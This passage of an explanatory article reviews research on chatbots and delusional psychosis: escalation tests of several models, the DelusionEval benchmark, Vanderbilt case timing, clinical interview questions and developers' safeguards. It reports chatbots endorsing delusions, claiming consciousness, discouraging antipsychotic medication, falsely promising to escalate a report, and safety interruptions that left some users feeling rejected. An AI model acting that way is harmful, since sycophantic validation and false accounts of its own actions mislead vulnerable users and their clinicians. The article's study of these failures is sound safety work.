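GPT-4o's answers changed the most obviously. With no conversation history, it denied having emotions or consciousness when asked whether it was conscious. After the full transcript, it called itself "an emergent mind". When Lee asked whether he might be unwell, it reassured him that the glitches in reality were real.

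Gemini often gave Lee safety advice without questioning his belief in the simulation. For example, it urged him to stay on his medication because this would help him keep cataloguing the glitches. That was a terrible reason for good advice, because Lee could drop the advice as soon as he decided that the simulation worked differently.

Claude and GPT-5.2 treated the same history as a sign that something was wrong. Without that history, GPT-5.2 sometimes interpreted Lee's statements as philosophy or metaphor. After 50 turns, it refused to help him run experiments on reality and told him that his interpretations were becoming fixed. Claude typically stopped the conversation, said it had helped build the delusion, and urged him to contact someone he knew. So the fourth step of the loop isn't inevitable, and a long history can also help a chatbot recognize that a user is ill.

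Nicholls and colleagues tested each combination of model, history and message only once, apart from a few repeats, and all the histories came from one invented man. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the study for using only five models and a loosely controlled script, and for leaving out delusions about the AI itself. The loose script is a limited problem, because every model received the same finished transcript. The last criticism isn't quite fair, since by the end of the transcript the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious. A larger problem is that nobody knows how a real patient would respond to Claude's abrupt change of tone. He might feel relieved, or feel betrayed and open a different chatbot.

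### Newer models on real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, August 2026) tests newer models on real chat histories. It uses 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 users who had experienced delusions. A newer model replied to each user message in place of the original chatbot, and another language model, GPT-5.1, judged the replies.

| Model | Endorses the delusion | Implies that it is sentient | Discourages self-harm |
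|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 16.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |

Each column uses its own set of excerpts, which the researchers chose because the original chatbot had shown that behaviour. The last column, for example, uses conversations in which the user had expressed suicidal thoughts. This selection makes the original chatbot's first two figures very high, so they don't show how it usually behaves.

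GPT-5.4 is a large improvement on GPT-4o, but newer models weren't always better. GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo. Larger models weren't reliably safer either, and extra reasoning made little difference. A model that rarely endorses delusions can still be unsafe in other ways. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, endorsed them in 9.0% of replies but discouraged self-harm in only 5.7%.

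GPT-5.4 did worse with longer histories. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This seems to contradict Nicholls and colleagues, who found that a long history made GPT-5.2 more careful, but the two tests cover different stretches of a conversation. Most of the improvement in GPT-5.2 came between no history and 50 turns, whereas *DelusionEval* usually started with some history and added hundreds of messages. A model might become more careful as the first signs of illness accumulate, then less careful as the conversation continues. Lee's story was also written to escalate, while a real history contains a lot of ordinary chat that could obscure the warning signs.

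The scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how a product behaves. The judge is a language model made by the same company as several of the models it judged. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on these excerpts, its new replies scored far better than the original ones, most of which GPT-4o had also written. Part of that gap exists because the researchers chose the worst excerpts, but stored memories and hidden instructions in the ChatGPT app may also have made the original replies worse.

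*DelusionEval* and Nicholls and colleagues both tested the models through the developer API rather than the app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the API with the app in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Its raters saw GPT-4o claim consciousness in both, and one noted that a GPT-5 conversation had calmed the user's more delusional impulses. But another rater observed that GPT-5 often seemed to validate a conspiracy theory briefly before correcting it, and someone who wants to believe the theory may stop reading before the correction.

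### Was GPT-4o responsible for the Vanderbilt cases?

The tests make it plausible that GPT-4o strengthened some users' delusions. Its replies endorsed more delusions than GPT-4 Turbo's, and they became much riskier in long conversations. In Moore and colleagues' chat logs, 81% of the chats with a known model were with GPT-4o. Twenty-four of Vanderbilt's 28 cases came after its release on 13 May 2024, though this timing may be weaker evidence than it first appears.

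The period after the release made up about 57% of the time the study covered, so an even spread would have put 16 of the 28 cases there. Chance alone would put 24 or more there only about once in 800 times, so the rate of recorded cases almost certainly rose. The monthly rate was about 4.5 times as high after the release as before, although with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from 1.6 to 18.

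GPT-4o is only one of the things that changed. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by late 2025 it had 800 million weekly users. Nobody recorded what share of Vanderbilt's patients used chatbots, but if it hypothetically rose from 5% in the earlier period to 23% in the later one, the number of cases would have risen about 4.5-fold even if chatbots had become no more dangerous. People may also have begun having longer and more personal conversations with chatbots, which would increase the number of cases without any change in the model.

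Doctors also became more alert as press reports multiplied in 2025. This would raise the count even if the number of affected patients had stayed the same.

The records don't show which model the patients used either. Only 15 of the 28 matched the search term "ChatGPT". Since four cases came before GPT-4o's release, at least 11 of those 15 came after it, but some of those patients may have used another ChatGPT model. GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the standard model for paying users by late August 2025, and the search continued for more than seven months after that. The early GPT-5 is also suspect, since it was the model that talked Lee into his simulation.

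Delays before treatment make the timing even less certain. A patient whose notes first mention ChatGPT in July 2024 could have become ill while talking to an older model.

May 2024 may also be the wrong date to test. Nicholls and colleagues used the original version of GPT-4o and found it only mildly flattering and the least warm of the five models they tested. They note that reports of delusions were infrequent until about a year later, after updates had made GPT-4o more sycophantic. They call the timing suggestive but can't tell whether cases increased or people paid more attention. If the updates caused the harm, cases should have risen sharply in the spring of 2025 and fallen after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Comparing case counts before and after May 2024 can't reveal that pattern, and with about one case a month, even a monthly count might not.

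Recorded cases became more frequent after May 2024. GPT-4o may have made some patients worse, but the increase is just as consistent with more people using chatbots and doctors paying closer attention. The Vanderbilt team could narrow this down by dating the cases of neutral use and AI-themed delusions in the same way. If those also became 4.5 times as common in the notes after May 2024, wider use and greater awareness would probably explain most of the increase. If AI psychosis rose much faster than both, a change in the chatbots would be more likely.

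Patients' own chat histories would be better evidence. ChatGPT's standard export records the date of each message and the model that wrote each reply. With the patients' permission, researchers could find out how many of the 24 had used GPT-4o before they got worse, and what it wrote to them.

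## What the finding means for care and for chatbot design

Psychiatrists can ask patients about chatbots without knowing whether chatbots cause psychosis. In Psychiatric News, Sheffield recommends that they find out how much and in what ways their patients use AI, and check in regularly. One of her reasons is that patients who rely on a chatbot may talk less to other people, which tends to worsen mental health in general.

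She also suggests validating the patient's experience, so that clinicians and family, instead of the chatbot, help the patient make sense of it. They can do this without agreeing with delusions, which a sycophantic chatbot might do. For example, a doctor can tell a student that it must be frightening to feel watched on the bus, and ask when it started, without accepting that anyone is watching her.

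Doctors have a reason to ask about chatbot use, since the Vanderbilt notes on 28 patients linked it with worse symptoms. The rest of Sheffield's advice is clinical judgement, because the study didn't test whether asking or acknowledging helps patients recover. *The Parallel Consultation* proposes randomised trials comparing structured questions and brief advice about AI with an ordinary first appointment.

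### Questions for a first appointment

*The Parallel Consultation*, published in August 2026, found no validated screening questions about patients' use of AI. According to *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, at least seven questionnaires measure problematic chatbot use, which isn't the same as psychosis. One of them, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, covers preoccupation, loss of control and trouble functioning. A man who falsely believes his tap water is poisoned, and spends ten minutes a day asking ChatGPT about it, might get a low score.

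*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer interview guide. AWARE stands for AI use, why, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning. Hudon, Bhat and colleagues based the guide on their reading of the literature, and they say that nobody has validated it and that it is not a screening tool. The short set of questions below is adapted from AWARE and *The Parallel Consultation*, with one added about sleep and drugs based on advice from Olisaeloka and colleagues.

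1. Many people use AI tools like ChatGPT, including for their mental health. Have you tried that?
2. Which ones do you use, how often, and what for?
3. Do you use them more when you can't sleep, or after drinking or taking drugs?
4. Do you feel that the chatbot understands you? What is it like when you can't use it?
5. Has it responded to your beliefs or experiences differently from the way other people did?
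6. Has it played any part in your decisions about medication or treatment?
7. Has using it changed your sleep, your work or your relationships?

A doctor should also ask what the patient thinks the replies mean. *The Parallel Consultation* describes a 33-year-old man with schizophrenia, stable on medication, who asked ChatGPT for routine home safety advice. He came to read its generic answers as warnings meant for him, stopped his antipsychotic and relapsed. A doctor who asked only whether the chatbot had agreed with his delusions could have missed the problem.

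Hudon and colleagues don't think every patient needs the full interview. A sensible compromise would be to ask everyone the first two questions and keep the rest for patients who have psychotic symptoms or rely heavily on a chatbot. They also point out that writing only "uses ChatGPT" in the record is of little clinical use, and their sample note includes the hours, the purpose and any effect on beliefs, treatment and daily life. *The Parallel Consultation* recommends making AI use a searchable item in the record, which would save future researchers some of the guesswork in the Vanderbilt study.

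### Reading the conversations

Patients may leave out the most important part of a conversation, so *The Parallel Consultation* advises doctors to ask what the patient typed. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest reading excerpts with the patient. In Shah and Morrin's *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the transcript showed that ChatGPT had discouraged the patient from taking olanzapine, which he then refused. The case shows that a transcript can reveal useful information, but it doesn't show that reading transcripts improves treatment.

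Few doctors could read a patient's entire chat history. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, which would take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A doctor could start with the days when the family first noticed a change, or when the patient stopped his medicine. Excerpts can mislead, though. Even with a complete transcript of one discussion, Shah and Morrin couldn't rule out that their patient had told ChatGPT in another chat how to behave.

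Consent matters because chat logs can be as private as a diary. They may also contain sensitive information about relatives or friends who never agreed to share it. Patients should be free to refuse to share their chats or to choose which excerpts to share, and they should know what will go into their medical record. A patient who already thinks people are monitoring him may take a demand for his chats as proof. Doctors also shouldn't paste a transcript into a public chatbot for a summary, since the company that runs it can see whatever they submit.

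### Whether to ask a patient to stop

Some clinicians favour a break from the chatbot. In *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk*, Gavin reports that Taylor, the Michigan psychiatrist, says a delusion faded in some cases after the person stopped using the chatbot or consulted a different one. Preda's *AI Induced Psychosis*, a special report for the American Psychiatric Association's news service, recommends pausing harmful AI exposure as part of the first response. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises a stricter position from Keshavan and colleagues, who support generative AI for people with serious mental illness or at risk of psychosis only as an addition to care and under a clinician's supervision.

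The written care plan for Shah and Morrin's patient included "no ChatGPT". He was in hospital under a compulsory order, and his doctors judged that he lacked the capacity to decide about chatbot use. They recognised that the ban limited his right to receive information under the European Convention on Human Rights, but considered it justified because it was temporary, targeted and under regular review. He improved over the next two weeks, but he was also taking olanzapine and sleeping again, so the ban may have contributed little to his improvement.

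A ban can also backfire, because the patient may carry on in secret or lose something that was helping him. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* notes that chatbots may give many people support, and suggests reducing problematic use gradually, as with behavioural addictions. Taylor advises families to ask questions and listen without judging, because people developing psychosis often shut out relatives who seem to be against them. The family can then gently introduce counterarguments and work towards getting the person to give up the chatbot. He recommends calling emergency services if the person or others are in danger.

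Taylor also suggests comparing the answers of different chatbots. This could help, but some models endorse delusions far more often than others, so the second chatbot may give a worse answer than the first.

For an acutely psychotic patient whose chatbot is telling him to refuse treatment, a short break seems reasonable. A student with mild symptoms who uses ChatGPT for coursework might only need to agree not to use it at night and not to discuss her suspicions with it. The 19-year-old who called his chatbot Noah agreed limits like these with his team. These are clinical judgements. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that nobody has yet shown that restricting chatbot use improves psychiatric outcomes.

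### What developers have changed

OpenAI announced its main changes for users with signs of psychosis or mania in October 2025. With advice from more than 170 clinicians, it trained GPT-5 to avoid affirming delusions and to guide people towards professional help. It also moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added reminders to take breaks. In a sample conversation, a user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges the fear, says that no aircraft can do that, and suggests talking to a doctor or a trusted friend.

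| Change | Reported effect | Covers psychosis or delusions? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 update, October 2025 | 65% fewer unsatisfactory replies in real use than the August version; 39% fewer than GPT-4o in clinicians' ratings; 92% of replies satisfactory in an automated test, up from 27% | Yes |
| Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models | Scores for sycophancy and encouraging delusions 70–85% lower than for Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes |
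| OpenAI's Trusted Contact, May 2026 | None found | No, serious self-harm concerns only |
| OpenAI's safety summaries, May 2026 | Safe replies up 39% for suicide and self-harm, and 52% for harm to others, on GPT-5.5 Instant | No |

Clinicians judged that the new model gave 39% fewer bad replies than GPT-4o. This is the smallest of OpenAI's October figures but probably the most informative, because it doesn't depend on OpenAI's automated grading. If GPT-4o had given 50 bad replies to a set of difficult messages, the new model would still have given about 30. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins, so even experts often differ about the right reply to a person in crisis.

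OpenAI has since made tests for delusions, psychosis and mania part of its standard checks before a release, according to *GPT-5.1*, its safety report on that model. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, gives its results in *Protecting well being of users*. These results come from the companies' own tests, but outside researchers have also found that some newer models endorse far fewer delusions than GPT-4o did. All of these findings are about chatbots' replies, so they can't show whether fewer users became ill.

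The 2026 measures have concentrated on other dangers. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT adds mental health safety feature* (2026) describes Trusted Contact, which lets an adult nominate someone whom ChatGPT may notify about serious self-harm concerns. Safety summaries are short, temporary notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), they cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They would apparently not cover a man who discusses a delusion about a secret mission in ten separate chats but threatens nobody. OpenAI also gives no starting rates for the improvements, so a 39% rise could mean from 50% to about 70%, or from 70% to about 97%.

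### Reporting harm and testing long conversations

When Allan Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him, he asked it to report the problem to OpenAI. It told him that it would escalate the conversation for internal review, which Adler describes as a false promise. When Adler ran OpenAI's own safety tools on the transcripts, they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team of human reviewers that could not keep up with the disturbing conversations.

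Olisaeloka and colleagues want companies to monitor chatbots after release and report adverse events, much as drug makers do. For now, Gavin says, people who have seen psychological effects in themselves or others can send accounts to the AI Psychological Research Coalition. The most useful reports would include the model, the dates and the relevant messages, along with any drugs, medicines or lost sleep. Without those details, investigators would be as unsure about causes as the Vanderbilt raters were.

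Testing long conversations is better supported, because experiments have shown that some models become riskier as a conversation grows. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions (THE Journal, *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features*, 2025). Researchers have proposed tests that escalate gradually. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) divides the development of a delusion into four phases. The first consists of three turns about ordinary tasks, and the second of three turns in which the user becomes more personal and starts to see patterns.

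Such a script is still much shorter than a real conversation of thousands of messages. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) object that most safety tests use small simulated test sets whose relationship to real use is unknown. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject, but the criticism is fair.

Companies have begun to test chatbots in longer conversations. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Anthropic has had newer models take over real older conversations partway through. In this test, which concerned suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 91% and Opus 4.1 scored 36%. The same method would suit tests about delusions, particularly if companies published results by conversation length.

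### The objection that cases are too rare

The Vanderbilt study found one recorded case for every 7,700 mental health patients. If the hospital had told all of them to give up chatbots, and this had prevented every recorded case, thousands of people would have lost a tool they may value for each person protected.

Many patients seem to benefit from chatbots. In a 2026 survey by the American Psychological Association, 68% of psychologists whose patients had used chatbots for mental health support reported that patients felt supported or validated, and 41% reported that patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills, according to the medical information service epocrates. However, 15% reported distorted thinking or delusions among these patients. These are percentages of psychologists, so they can't show how many patients were helped or harmed. Only 6.3% of the psychologists invited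 took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

*The Parallel Consultation* cites better evidence of benefit, a review of 29 randomised trials in which therapy chatbots moderately reduced symptoms of depression. But the trials tested programs built for therapy, and most patients use general products such as ChatGPT.

The objection is strong against blanket bans but weaker against safeguards that ordinary users barely notice. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without safety summaries. Clumsier safeguards can do harm. In an interview study of 19 people who used chatbots for mental health support, some felt rejected at their lowest point when a safety message interrupted the conversation. One began to censor what they typed, which could hide the signs a safeguard needs to detect.

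Asking patients about chatbots is much less of a burden than restricting chatbots. Spending one minute on the question with each of Vanderbilt's 215,712 patients would have taken about 90 hours a month, shared among all the clinicians who saw them. There is a small risk that doctors who ask will start blaming chatbots for illnesses with other causes, so they should keep asking about sleep and drugs too.

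Early psychosis services are the obvious place for the longer interview. First-episode patients made up 61% of the Vanderbilt cases, and the teams treating them already spend time with families and have good reason to find out why someone might refuse treatment. If 2,000 of Vanderbilt's patients had been in a first episode, a ten-minute conversation with each would have taken about eight hours a month across the medical centre, which is little staff time to lose if their risk turns out to be no higher than other patients'.
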